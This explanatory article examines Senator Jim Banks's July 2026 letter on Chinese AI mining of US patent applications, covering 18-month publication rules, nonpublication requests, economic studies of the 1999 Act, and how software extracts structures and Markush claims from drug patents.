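# Senator Jim Banks's 2026 call for patent safeguards against Chinese AI mining of US applications

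## The letter of July 2026 and what it asks for

On 6 July 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Chinese companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to search US patent applications. His office published the full text a day later in *Sen. Banks Urges Commerce Department to Protect American Innovation* (2026). The letter is about biotechnology, mainly drugs. He writes that the companies slightly alter the inventions they find and file their own patents before the original inventors have a product on the market.

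Banks calls the practice "patent scraping", a term he uses twice without defining. In context, it means mining published patent applications, now with AI, to develop and patent modified versions of the inventions in them. He uses "derivative patent" to mean a rival's patent on such a modified version. Neither term is a category in patent law.

Lutnick received the letter because his department includes the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), the agency that examines, publishes and grants patents. John Squires has led it since September 2025. Banks thanks the agency for its "engagement so far" and urges both men to "continue prioritizing reform" and to protect inventions that AI makes easier to copy, but he proposes no specific reform.

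### Patents in brief

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States, it normally expires 20 years after filing, and a patent applies only in the country or region that granted it. In exchange for this right, the inventor discloses the invention. Andrei Iancu, who ran the USPTO in the first Trump administration, said in ChinaTalk's *Innovation Emergency with Trump 1.0's Patent Director* that the creator gets exclusivity and, in return, "the public has the right to see it and potentially use it". A company from any country that reads a competitor's published application is therefore using the patent system as intended.

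A patent application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. For a drug, that usually means chemical structures, methods of making them and test results. The claims state what the owner may stop others from doing. A rival can learn from the whole specification, but the owner's exclusive right covers only what is claimed.

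Examiners compare each application with the prior art, which is everything that counts as already known, such as earlier patents and applications, scientific papers, and products on sale. The invention must be new and not obvious given the prior art. Examiners judge this as of the priority date, which is the date of the earliest filing the application relies on.

Drug companies file patent applications early because most patent systems, including those of the United States and China, favor whoever files first. A company that waits risks losing the patent to a competitor or spoiling the novelty of its invention with its own publications. Investors also want to see a filing before they pay for trials. But the company cannot sell the drug until a regulator approves it, and the laboratory work, animal studies and human trials that come first often take around ten years. Most applications become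 public 18 months after the priority date, so anyone can read about the invention for several years before the drug goes on sale.

This interval worries Banks, who complains that rivals file before the original company reaches the market. But patent law compares a rival's filing date with the original company's priority date, not its product launch. If a US company files on a new molecule in 2026 and expects to sell it in 2036, a Chinese company that files in 2029 is seven years ahead of the launch but three years behind the US filing. It cannot validly patent the same molecule, because the US application is already prior art, so it needs a different one.

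### The argument, claim by claim

Banks begins by stating, uncontroversially, that the Chinese Communist Party has treated biotechnology as a strategic sector since the 1980s. PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026) also traces the rise of the Chinese drug industry to that decade, when the state started Project 863, a national research program.

Banks then argues that cheap drug ingredients and generic medicines drew too many US companies to China, and that the United States now depends on Chinese suppliers. This claim is also well supported. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar point to a Senate committee the same month. Ezell (2026), in *Foreign Ownership and Control in America's Drug Supply Chain*, describes how ingredient production is increasingly moving abroad, mainly to China but also to India. Banks supports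 the point with the only statistic in his letter, a survey figure of 79% that concerns manufacturing contracts rather than patents.

Banks also claims in the letter that Chinese companies "routinely examine" US drug patents to find promising compounds. That is very likely true, and it would be true of drug companies in most countries. The industry has many fast followers, companies that develop their own drugs against a target or mechanism that another company has already disclosed. In *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government commission, uses similar language about China, describing an industry that for decades replicated proven therapies and made generics at scale. But the commission adds that over the past five years China has stopped being only a follower. The Council on Foreign Relations puts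 China's biotech licensing at $137.7 billion in 2025, a tenfold increase from 2021. Describing Chinese companies only as copiers of American inventions leaves out much of the current trade.

Banks makes the new allegation in one sentence, writing that Chinese companies now use AI "to rapidly mine patent applications and research disclosures" and file derivative patents before the original drug is on sale. He states this as fact but names no company that has done it and no drug or patent that resulted, and he cites no study that measured it. The news agency IANS reported the letter two days later without adding an example. It noted that Beijing has consistently denied the broader American accusations that it acquires foreign technology through industrial policy and hacking.

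Two details in that sentence affect what the government could do. "Research disclosures" presumably includes journal articles and conference papers, which the USPTO does not control. And "scraping" suggests something furtive, although the USPTO makes its data freely available. *Recent Developments in AI and USPTO Open Data* (Beliveau and Ma, 2022) describes that data as one of the world's largest publicly accessible collections of scientific, technical and commercial information, and presents its use in AI research and development as a benefit. Banks speaks of theft and appropriation, but the reading he describes can be done without a break-in or breach of confidence.

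Banks argues that companies have less reason to pay for research if competitors can take an invention, make minor changes and win regulatory approval first. Few economists would disagree with that reasoning. The dispute is over whether competitors can do all of this, and how often. In support, Banks cites only China's "rapid drug approval process."

Banks's last claim is that low-quality applications written by AI "can burden patent systems" and "may further strain" an agency that already has a large backlog. He is more cautious here, and he does not say that the filers are Chinese. This problem and Chinese companies' mining of American applications could each be serious without the other, so they need separate evidence and probably separate remedies.

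### Where the 79% comes from

Banks writes that 79% of US biotech companies said they had one or more contracts or product agreements with manufacturers that were based in China or had Chinese owners. He takes the figure from a 2024 survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's main US trade group. His wording closely matches that of the Reuters article *Trade association survey shows 79% of US biotech companies contract with Chinese* (2024), but Reuters gives the figure as 79% of 124 respondents.

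BIO ran the survey while Congress was debating the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to keep federal money away from certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. Fierce Pharma, in *BIO survey to elucidate US biopharma's reliance on Chinese CDMOs*, described the questions. (A CDMO is a contract development and manufacturing organization, a company that other drugmakers hire to develop or produce their products.) BIO asked its members how many programs they had with Chinese contractors, how long a switch would take and how many patients a disruption would affect. Fierce Pharma later obtained a copy of the results:

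- 134 people answered, on behalf of 124 companies. BIO counts about 1,200 members worldwide.
- Most respondents worked for companies with fewer than 250 employees; about 19% came from companies with more than a thousand.
- 79% had at least one contract or product that a Chinese contractor supported, and about 9% had more than 25 such contracts.
- The services included toxicology tests, raw materials and cell-line growth as well as manufacturing in the ordinary sense.

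The 79% figure therefore covers companies with very different degrees of dependence. Reuters reported that 74% of respondents used Chinese companies for preclinical and clinical services, while 30% used China-linked companies to make approved medicines. The figure also can't be applied to American biotech companies as a whole. About a tenth of BIO's members took part, companies with Chinese contractors had an obvious reason to answer, and the membership includes foreign companies such as Novartis and Roche.

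The figure is still plausible. BioCentury's own survey found that an overwhelming majority of biotechs expected the legislation to set back their drug pipelines (*Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech*, 2024), which is consistent with heavy reliance on Chinese contractors. BIO itself used the results to argue for more time. The day after they came out, BIO (2024) welcomed a new draft of the bill for giving companies "a reasonable timeframe" to move away from Chinese manufacturers. Congress has since enacted the BIOSECURE Act (Schmitz, *BIOSECURE, Tariffs, And The New CDMO Reality For Biopharma Innovators*, 2026), so a separate law already addresses manufacturing dependence.

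Manufacturing could matter to intellectual property in one way, through a leak of trade secrets. A contractor that makes a drug learns things about it that the owner has never published, and a dishonest contractor could misuse them. Patent scraping, as Banks describes it, uses documents that anyone can download, so a US company with no Chinese supplier would be just as exposed.

### What the letter can do

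A senator's letter is not binding, so Banks cannot order the USPTO to write a rule or even to reply. Congress as a whole can change the law and the budget, and its committees can call officials to testify. A letter mostly puts a request on the record, and its influence depends on what the senator asks for and what he can do if the agency refuses.

Many such letters make specific requests. In December 2025, four senators objected to a reported plan to charge patent fees based on a patent's value, and requested a briefing by 9 January and a response by 30 January (Schiff, Whitehouse and colleagues, *Letter to Commerce and USPTO on Patent Tax Proposal*, 2025). On 10 February, Senator Chris Coons raised the plan with Lutnick in person at a hearing, and Lutnick said it was not under consideration (IPO, *Coons Raises Reported "Patent Tax" at Appropriations Hearing*, 2026). The committee holding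 that hearing helps set the department's budget, so letters alone may get less of a response. At a House hearing in March 2026, Representative Jamie Raskin complained that the USPTO was not answering requests from Congress.

Banks's July letter is less demanding than one he sent in May 2026 to Lutnick and four other senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI. In the May letter, he asked questions and requested a staff briefing within 60 days (Banks, 2026). The July letter contains no questions, deadline or request for a briefing. It reads as encouragement to an agency that he believes is already working on the problem.

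Banks does not say what this "engagement" consists of, and the public record does not show it. At the March hearing, transcribed in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Crouch, 2026), members pressed Squires about China several times. Scott Fitzgerald asked whether Chinese applicants could get faster US examination based on a rubber-stamp approval at home. Ben Cline asked about Chinese companies that sue American ones and use the lawsuits to extract trade secrets. In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026), Squires brought up the number of challenges that Huawei, DJI and other Chinese companies bring against US patents. These issues concern examination, litigation and the validity of granted patents, not the mining of applications for drug ideas.

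David Cavanaugh of the law firm WilmerHale collects the USPTO's routine announcements each month in *PTAB/USPTO Update*. The USPTO news in the edition covering July (Cavanaugh, 2026) includes nothing on patent scraping, and neither does the news in his May edition. Banks's other worry has a clearer public record. BioWorld reported in May 2024 that the USPTO was seeking comments on AI-generated material that litigants might pass off as prior art. The engagement Banks has in mind may have been a private conversation between his staff and the agency, which would not normally leave a public record.

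Banks has a receptive reader in Lutnick. Asked about slow patent examination at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Lutnick said of the patent office that "the Chinese are abusing us", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Lutnick Pledges to Tackle Patent Backlog, China 'Abuse' of USPTO* (2025).

### The steps between an application and the harm

Banks moves from the mining of applications to weaker American research in a few sentences. Several things have to happen in between, and the harm he describes occurs only if all of them do:

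1. **Disclosure.** The US company's application becomes public well before its drug is on sale, and it reveals enough for a competitor to work from.
2. **Reading.** A Chinese company finds the application and uses AI to extract the useful chemistry or biology. For AI to be part of the problem, the software must do this sooner, more cheaply or better than the company's own chemists and patent staff, who could always read the same document.
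3. **Modification.** The company arrives at a changed molecule that still works as a medicine and is safe enough to test in people. If it wants to sell the drug where the US company holds a patent, the molecule must also fall outside that patent's claims.
4. **Patenting.** A patent office accepts the changed molecule as new and non-obvious, even though the original application now counts against it as prior art. Here the "minor modifications" in the letter become a difficulty for the copier: the smaller the change, the easier it is for an examiner to call it obvious.
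5. **Approval.** The Chinese company completes its own trials and wins approval before the US company does, in a market where the US company hoped to sell.
6. **Loss.** The US company loses enough revenue, or its investors fear that it will, for them to spend less on the next drug.

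## How a US application becomes public, and what early publication does

Under *35 USC 122*, available on OpenJurist, the USPTO must publish each patent application "promptly after the expiration of a period of 18 months" from the priority date. A company that files a preliminary application and takes a year to file the full one therefore has only six months of secrecy left.

The USPTO publishes applications without waiting to decide whether the invention deserves a patent. Squires told Congress in March 2026 that applicants were waiting an average of 22.2 months for an examiner's first response, so the public can usually read an application before its owner knows what the examiner thinks of it.

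### What stays secret

The USPTO does not publish design applications, applications under a national-security secrecy order, or applications that are no longer pending at month 18. A company that changes its mind can withdraw its application in time to keep its invention secret, but it loses its filing date.

The USPTO also does not publish provisional applications. A provisional secures a filing date, and the applicant then has a year to file a full application that relies on it. Once the USPTO publishes the full application, however, anyone can obtain a copy of the provisional.

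If a company's foreign applications describe an invention in less detail than its US one, it can keep the extra detail out of the published US application by sending the USPTO a redacted copy within 16 months of the priority date. This seldom helps much with a drug, because the foreign application also has to teach a skilled person how to make the drug.

### The nonpublication request

An applicant can keep the whole application secret until grant by filing a nonpublication request. In return, it gives up patents in every country that publishes at 18 months, which includes nearly all the large drug markets. USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, a chapter of the agency's examination manual, contains the conditions:

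- The request must arrive with the application. The agency cannot waive this, and it refuses even a request that the applicant mails separately on the same day.
- The request must be conspicuous. A sentence buried among ordinary paragraphs does not count.
- The applicant must certify that the invention "has not and will not be the subject of" an application in a country, or under a treaty, that requires publication at 18 months.
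- Whoever signs the certification must first make an actual inquiry into the applicant's plans.

An applicant who has not decided whether to file abroad does not qualify, because the USPTO requires an affirmative intent not to do so. A company cannot rely on its past habit of filing only in the US.

Drug companies almost never have that intent. They usually need sales in Europe and Asia as well as the United States to recover a new drug's costs, so they need patents there too. Most therefore file an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets them choose countries later. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes PCT applications at 18 months. Filing a PCT application rules out the request, even if the company abandons the application before publication.

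A company that asks for secrecy and later decides to file abroad must either withdraw the request before the foreign filing or notify the USPTO within 45 days after it. If it does neither, the US application counts as abandoned. The USPTO's *Notice of Foreign Filing* concedes that the agency is unlikely to notice. Examination may continue, and the USPTO may even grant a patent on the abandoned application. If the delay was unintentional, the owner can pay a fee and ask the agency to revive the application. If the owner never discovers the mistake, a competitor's lawyers may find it years later, when the drug is earning money. A false certification can also invalidate the patent and bring disciplinary action against the attorney, according to JD Supra's *Nonpublication Requests For Patent Applications Part 3*.

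This trade-off is particularly bad for a company worried about Chinese copying. To keep its US application secret, the company would have to give up a patent in China. A Chinese rival that learned the molecule's structure could then make and sell it in China without modifying it.

### How secrecy until grant ended

Before the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the USPTO kept every application secret until it granted a patent, and it never published the ones that failed. Most other countries already published applications at 18 months. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) traces the change in US law to the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, after which the United States agreed in 1994 to align its rules with those of other countries.

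Opponents held the legislation up for five years. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that it would harm inventors, discourage new inventions, and reduce small inventors' protection relative to large multinational corporations. Some opponents also feared foreign copying, a concern Banks raised again in 2026 over Chinese AI. Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, attacked an earlier version of the bill as the "Steal American Technologies Act".

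Congress's stated reason for the Act was that American researchers wasted money on duplicate research because they could not find out what their foreign competitors were working on until a US patent issued. Those competitors did not have this problem, because patent offices abroad published applications at 18 months.

The compromise let applicants who did not file abroad keep their applications secret by submitting a nonpublication request. Rohrabacher co-sponsored the bill that contained this provision. President Clinton signed the Act on 29 November 1999, and the USPTO applied 18-month publication to applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 under its rule *Changes to Implement Eighteen-Month Publication of Patent Applications*.

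The change was large for inventors who filed only in the United States. A patent took about three and a half years to issue in 2000, so the Act took away roughly two years of secrecy. In the published version of their study, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) put the loss at about a year and a half. But a drug company that also filed in Europe in 1995 already lacked that secrecy, because the European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since 1977.

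### One drug from filing to grant

Suppose the company from the earlier example files a provisional application on its new molecule in January 2026 and expects to sell the drug in 2036.

| Month | Date | Event | What rivals can read | What the owner can enforce in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 2026 | Provisional application | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 | January 2027 | Full US application and PCT application | Nothing | Nothing |
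| 18 | July 2027 | Publication by the USPTO and WIPO | The whole application | Nothing yet |
| 30 | July 2028 | National filings in China, Japan, Europe and elsewhere | Translations, as each office publishes them | Nothing yet |
| 34 | November 2028 | First response from the US examiner | The examiner's objections and the company's replies | Nothing yet |
| 40 | May 2029 | US patent granted | The final claims | The patent, in court |
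| About 120 | 2036 | Drug goes on sale | The product itself | The patent, in court |

The dates of the first response and the grant are based on the averages Squires gave Congress, which were 22.2 months to a first response and 27.9 months to a final outcome. Both are counted here from the full US application. The averages cover every field of technology, and an application with disputed claims can take much longer. Both averages rose during 2025 because the agency was working through its oldest cases first.

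For about 22 months, from July 2027 to May 2029, rivals can study the molecule and the owner cannot sue anyone over it. A Chinese company that files its own application in January 2029 has had the text for a year and a half. The owner's position is even weaker in China, where its application reaches the patent office only in July 2028 and then needs a separate examination.

### Royalties for the period before grant

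The 1999 Act gave owners some compensation for this gap through provisional rights, which are unrelated to provisional applications. Under section 154(d) of the patent statute, the owner of a granted patent can claim a reasonable royalty from anyone who made, used, sold or imported the claimed invention in the United States between publication and grant. In the example, the royalty period would be July 2027 to May 2029.

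The owner can claim nothing until the patent issues, and gets no royalty if the application fails. In *In re Forest* (Chen, 2025), the federal court that hears patent appeals applied this rule strictly. Donald Forest had filed an application in 2016 that relied on one from 1995, so any patent would have expired in 2015. He argued that he could still collect royalties for the period between publication and grant. The court disagreed and dismissed his appeal, because provisional rights exist only if a patent issues before its expiry date.

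Other conditions make the royalties hard to collect. Klarquist's *Provisional Rights; Pre-Issuance Reasonable Royalty (Sec. 154(d))* lists them:

- The rival must have had actual notice of the published application. It is not enough that the rival could have found it. An owner can create a record by sending the rival a copy.
- The claims in the patent must be substantially identical to those in the published application. Examiners often make applicants narrow their claims, and a change of substance can forfeit the royalty.
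- The owner must sue within six years of the grant.

WIPO's publication of a PCT application can also start the royalty period if the application covers the United States, although an application published in another language must first be translated into English. Patent owners have made little use of these provisional rights, and Bloomberg Law's *Provisional Rights Under 35 U.S.C. §154(d)* is subtitled "The First, Sleepy Decade".

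The notice requirement might be easier to meet against a company that mines applications, since its search records could show that it had the document. But provisional rights would still offer little protection against patent scraping as Banks describes it. The company owes a royalty only for the invention as claimed, and it is trying to make a different molecule. It also owes nothing for reading the application or for laboratory work in Shanghai.

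### What the USPTO releases

The USPTO publishes new applications every week. Each one includes the full specification and claims, the drawings, and the names of the inventors. The agency also opens the file, so anyone can follow the examiner's objections and the applicant's replies. A competitor can learn from this exchange which claims are at risk of rejection.

The format matters as much as the content for anyone who wants to use software. The USPTO offers an open data portal and technical resources for XML, a format that labels each part of a document so that a program can find it. A user can download applications in bulk and does not have to open them one at a time. For drug patents, several kinds of material need special handling:

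- **Chemical structures** appear as drawings in the text. The bulk files also include many of them in formats that chemistry software can open directly.
- **Sequence listings** give the order of the building blocks in a protein, DNA or RNA molecule. Applicants now file them as structured data, which suits antibodies and gene therapies particularly well.
- **Tables** often hold the test results, such as how strongly each of a hundred related compounds blocks a target.

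The application lists related compounds with their structures and test results, which is very useful to a medicinal chemist. It leaves out failed experiments the company chose not to report, most of the manufacturing knowledge that accumulates later, and the results of human trials that have not yet begun.

In December 2026 the USPTO asked suppliers what AI tools could convert patent applications into cleaner, publication-ready data, according to FedScoop's *USPTO researching AI-driven patent publication modernization*. It wants to start with pre-grant publications, of which there are about 450,000 a year, and later add about 325,000 granted patents. Around 40% of applications contain content that needs special coding or processing, which the agency calls complex work units. The tools would have to convert text, tables and equations, and check the result. Suppliers have until 8 January 2027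 to respond.

The USPTO wants the AI to be American-built and the data to stay in the United States. Those conditions protect the production process, but the finished publications will be open to everyone, and better conversion will help a Chinese drug company's software as much as an American one's. When the agency first processed publications in-house, it said they were meant to notify the public, help people search for prior art and widen access to technical knowledge. Machine-readable text serves all of these purposes and helps examiners with their own searches. It still fits awkwardly with Banks's request that the agency protect inventions that AI makes easier to copy.

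### What happened to research after 1999

The Act created a natural experiment because it made US applications public earlier without changing when European ones were published. Hegde and colleagues studied 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with an equivalent application at the European Patent Office. They compared what happened to the US and European applications in each pair before and after the Act. Since both describe the same invention, a difference that appears only after the Act probably comes from earlier US publication.

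They found that knowledge spread faster:

- Later patents cited the US patents 14.7% more often over ten years.
- The earliest citations arrived 25% to 29% sooner.
- Patents that were already very similar became less so, while patents on related but more distant technologies moved closer together.

In a separate comparison of companies, those whose patent publications the Act brought forward by about 16 months more than average increased their research and development (R&D) spending by 4%. Hegde and colleagues calculate that the government would have had to raise the R&D tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points to get the same effect. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies learned of rival projects earlier and duplicated less work. The economists see these results as a reason not to restrict publication.

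Banks could argue that some of the additional citations may come from the conduct he objects to, since a patent on a modified drug will often cite the original. A citation count doesn't show whether a company learned from an invention and did something new, or made a small change and took the market.

Hegde and colleagues found fewer near-duplicates after earlier publication, which suggests that it did not mainly encourage close copying. This may be partly because a published application stops later applicants from patenting the same thing. They also found more overlap among less similar inventions, which they interpret as inventors taking smaller steps. Banks's complaint about minor modifications may therefore still have some merit.

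### Evidence that publication can hurt

The strongest support for Banks comes from *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas. Valentine compared companies that stood to lose secrecy under the Act, because their patents had typically come out more than 18 months after filing, with companies whose patents had come out sooner. Over the five years after the change, the affected companies cut their R&D intensity (research spending relative to company size) by 10% to 13% compared with the others.

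The largest quarter of companies did not change their research intensity, while smaller ones cut theirs significantly. The smaller companies also obtained fewer patents per dollar of research and lost market share to the largest. These results are close to what the Nobel laureates had predicted and resemble what Banks fears for biotech start-ups.

One objection is that the Act took effect just as the dot-com bubble burst, when many technology companies were cutting their budgets anyway. Valentine found that the main result held both when excluding high-tech companies and when using European companies as the comparison group, and that the same pattern did not appear around the 1991 downturn.

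Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found that access to other companies' patents led companies to innovate more, while giving away business plans in their own patents led them to innovate less. Companies with the most to lose changed the wording of their patents to hide commercially useful information. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, compared how long each company's patents had stayed secret with how long its rivals' had. Innovation rose at companies whose rivals had to reveal more, and fell at companies whose own information reached competitors.

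This may explain much of the difference between the estimates of a 4% rise in research spending and a fall of 10% or more. Valentine sorted companies by their own past delays, which picks out those with the most to reveal. Hegde and colleagues used the average delay in each field of technology, so a company they count as heavily exposed usually had rivals whose secrets also came out early. They prefer this measure because a company's own delays may depend on its size or legal budget.

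A large drugmaker with many projects and a staff that monitors competitors will probably gain from a system in which everyone publishes early. A start-up with one molecule has less use for other companies' disclosures and much more to lose from its own. Chinese companies that file abroad also have to publish at 18 months, so American companies can mine their applications in return, but this helps little if a start-up can't afford to act on what it finds.

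### How many applicants choose secrecy

Applicants' choices are further evidence on whether early publication hurts them. Hegde and colleagues cite research showing that only about 8% of patent applicants opt out of it. Many of the others had no choice, because they also wanted patents abroad. But applicants who sought only a US patent could have asked for secrecy, and about 85% of the patents they filed for between late 2000 and 2005 went through ordinary publication. For drugs and medical instruments the share was about 93%, and small American companies in that field were no more likely than large ones to choose secrecy.

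Applicants weren't saving secrecy for their best inventions either. Among patents filed in 2001, those kept secret until grant received fewer citations on average than those published early. The most-cited 1% of patents owned by small US inventors contained 198 patents, only one of which had been kept secret until grant.

The commercial benefits of publication may explain this. It shows investors and possible partners that the invention exists and roughly what the patent could cover. Hegde and colleagues cite other research that found the Act accelerated technology licensing and corporate venture investment. Boot and Vladimirov (2025), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, argue that companies can also cooperate more easily and profitably when they patent improvements to existing technology. They add that this weakens investment in disruptive technology, and that some companies rely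 more on trade secrets to counter it. However, IESE Insight's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* describes how the Act drew in short-term speculators at the expense of stable investment.

These figures weaken the idea that inventors generally see early publication as harmful. They are less informative about the drugs Banks has in mind, because the owner of a promising molecule normally wants patents abroad and so has no choice about publication. Its filings therefore don't show whether it would have preferred secrecy.

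### How well the old results apply to AI

All the evidence on the Act comes from a time when most readers of patent applications were people. Comparing US and European patents works only because publication in Europe did not automatically reach inventors in the United States. Hegde and colleagues checked this assumption. They found that the Act had a larger effect when they used Japanese counterparts, which few Americans could read, and the smallest effect on PCT applications, which WIPO was already publishing in one place.

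The assumption is much less realistic today because software can search every patent office and translate the results. A determined competitor would find the same drug in WIPO's database even if the USPTO published nothing. For a company that files under the PCT, US publication probably adds little to what its rivals can learn, and so causes little of the harm.

AI could also increase both of the effects that Kim and Valentine measured. When software does the searching, a company can learn more from its rivals' applications, and its rivals can learn more from its own. The losses might grow faster if a program can also suggest a working modification. On the other hand, a start-up can now monitor thousands of applications, which once required a whole department. The studies of the Act can't show which effect is stronger, because these tools did not exist at the time.

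The findings also are not specific to China. The Chinese drug industry of the early 2000s mostly made ingredients and generics, and the researchers did not separate foreign imitators from domestic ones. Their R&D results cover all industries together, and Hegde and colleagues drew their companies from Compustat, a database of mainly listed companies, whereas many biotech start-ups are private.

Timing also weakens the case against the 18-month rule. The Act brought disclosure forward by one and a half to two years on average. The change was larger for slow applications. A tenth of those filed in 2005 took more than 61 months to issue, or more than 43 months after publication. Even 43 months is well under half the time a new drug usually takes to reach the market. For the example drug that goes on sale in 2036, a return to secrecy until grant would delay US publication from July 2027 to May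 2029. Rivals would still have seven years to work from the patent before the drug went on sale, and they could have read the PCT version while the US application was still secret.

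## How software reads drug patents and proposes modified molecules

Drug companies analyzed each other's patents long before AI. Their chemists read new applications, and commercial database companies paid indexers to redraw the claimed structures so that subscribers could search them. By 2015, free software did part of this work. *SureChEMBL* (Papadatos, Davies and colleagues, 2015) describes a public database that extracted chemical structures from patent text and images every day. The database already held 17 million compounds from 14 million documents.

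A company that wants to design a competing drug needs more than a list of compounds. The usual steps are:

| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Files from patent offices | A searchable archive | Missing or badly scanned pages |
| Semantic search | A description of a disease, protein or drug | The most relevant applications | Similar wording, different chemistry |
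| Structure recognition | Drawings of molecules | Molecules as text | A wrong bond or mirror-image form |
| Markush parsing | A drawn core and a list of options | A machine-readable family of molecules | A missed option or condition |
| Data extraction | Test results and sequence listings | Each compound with its results | A result attached to the wrong compound |
| Target linking | Names of compounds, proteins and diseases | Compounds paired with targets | A solvent mistaken for a drug |
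| Ranking | Structures and results | A shortlist | A manufacturing intermediate on the list |
| Design and claim check | The shortlist and the claims | New molecules that seem to fall outside the claims | A molecule that the claims do cover |

### Collecting and searching applications

The USPTO's bulk data includes MOL files, which record a molecule's atoms and bonds in machine-readable form. A program with one of these files can often get the structure without interpreting the drawing, though the files leave out some details, such as a mark showing that a group may attach at any of several places on a ring. *MarkushGrapher-2* (Strohmeyer, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognition system that was trained at IBM Research and ETH Zurich using MOL files from 2010 to 2025.

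A company can use an existing archive instead of building its own. According to EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute in 2025, SureChEMBL covers more than 43 million patent documents and 31 million structures, and anyone can download them in bulk. It recently added Chinese patents to those from the United States, Europe, Japan and WIPO.

The software next has to find the relevant documents. A keyword search misses applications that describe the same idea in different words, so the software uses semantic search, in which a language model turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can compare a query with every stored patent and return the closest matches. Patent examiners' search tools work the same way, according to Mondaq.

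*Enhancing patent retrieval using automated patent summarization* (2025) represented each patent by 1,024 numbers and searched a collection of 200,000. It cut each text off at 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was enough for the claims but would lose most of the test results in a long drug application. Good search doesn't need a large model. In *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings* (2026), a compact model outperformed one 23 times its size on 10,000 test queries.

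Chemists can also search by structure. The software lists the small groups of atoms, or features, in each molecule. These form the molecule's fingerprint, and the software measures how much two fingerprints overlap. The usual measure is Tanimoto similarity, the number of features two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 38, the similarity is 38 ÷ 52, or 0.73. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a system that retrieves patents on compounds scoring above 0.7 against a molecule of interest.

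### Recognizing structures in drawings

When a patent shows a molecule only as a picture, the software has to convert it into text, a step chemists call optical chemical structure recognition. The most common text format is SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of characters, such as CCO for ethanol.

Software now reads drawings of single molecules well. *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that read 93.8% of 5,719 drawings from US patents exactly right. But progress has slowed. Under a slightly looser scoring rule, the system reached 93.9%, compared with 93.8% for MolNexTR, a 2024 program.

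At that error rate, an application with 120 drawn molecules would produce about seven mistakes. Andonian and colleagues sorted 344 of their system's errors. The system connected the atoms wrongly in 196 cases and got only the three-dimensional arrangement wrong in 136. Errors in arrangement are easy to overlook but can matter a great deal, because mirror-image forms of a drug may act differently in the body.

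Accuracy also depends on the source. In *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), the same system scored 92.8% on one set of patent drawings and 85.0% on another. Banks also worries about the mining of "research disclosures", and journal articles can be harder for software to read than patents. In *MolRecBench-Wild*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,029 structures from 820 recent chemistry papers and concluded that current systems were still unreliable on such images.

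### Parsing a Markush claim

Drug patent applicants usually write Markush claims, which can cover molecules they have not made. A Markush claim defines a family of molecules by a core structure and a list of permitted substituents, the atoms or groups attached to the core. The name comes from Eugene Markush, who used this form of claim in a 1924 dye patent.

A hypothetical claim has three variable positions, with 20 options at the first (R1), 15 at the second (R2) and 30 at the third (R3). It would cover 20 × 15 × 30 = 9,000 molecules. If the applicant had made and tested 120 of them, that would be 1.3% of the total.

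The figure of 120 compounds is realistic. *Congenericity of Claimed Compounds in Patent Applications* (Falaguera and Mestres, 2021) found a median of 98 individual compounds per patent in 851 US drug patents. The figure of 9,000 is low because one entry in a list can stand for many substituents. For example, the common entry "C1–C6 alkyl" covers 33 different carbon groups, not counting mirror-image forms.

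To read such a claim, software has to combine the drawing of the core with the text that defines R1, R2 and R3. The text may set conditions, such as allowing R2 to be chlorine only when R1 is hydrogen, or may refer to a definition many pages away. Strohmeyer and colleagues tested their system on 103 examples that included both a drawing and text. It read the drawing correctly in 56% of them, the list of substituents in 22%, and both in 13%.

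Andonian and colleagues later reached 64% on the same drawings under a stricter test, but they excluded the text that defines the substituents from their scoring. That text matters to anyone trying to avoid a claim, because software that misses one of the 30 options at R3 will treat 300 claimed molecules as free to use.

General-purpose AI models were much worse at this but are improving quickly. Strohmeyer and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 read 3% of the 103 drawings correctly. Four months later, Andonian and colleagues reported 41% for GPT-5.6 on the same measure. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what a company could do in December 2026.

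Companies with enough money can instead subscribe to MARPAT or DWPIM, two commercial databases of Markush claims that people have indexed by hand. Better AI would therefore help small companies more than large ones that already subscribe.

Once the claim is in a structured form, ordinary chemistry software can list all 9,000 molecules. Language models are poor at this step. *R-GroundBench* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked models to put a named substituent at a given position on a core and write out the result. GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time when given the core as text and 16% when given a picture. A simple program with a lookup table got 88%. Models did better with four answers to choose from, scoring above 90% on easy questions, but most general-purpose models fell to between 56% and 66% when the obvious clues were removed.

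A well-designed system therefore uses a language model to interpret the document and conventional software to build the molecules. *BioMiner* (2026), which reads journal articles, works this way.

### Extracting test results, sequences and targets

A competitor can see from the test results which molecules work. The most common measure is the IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves the activity of its target, usually a protein involved in the disease. A lower IC50 means a more potent compound.

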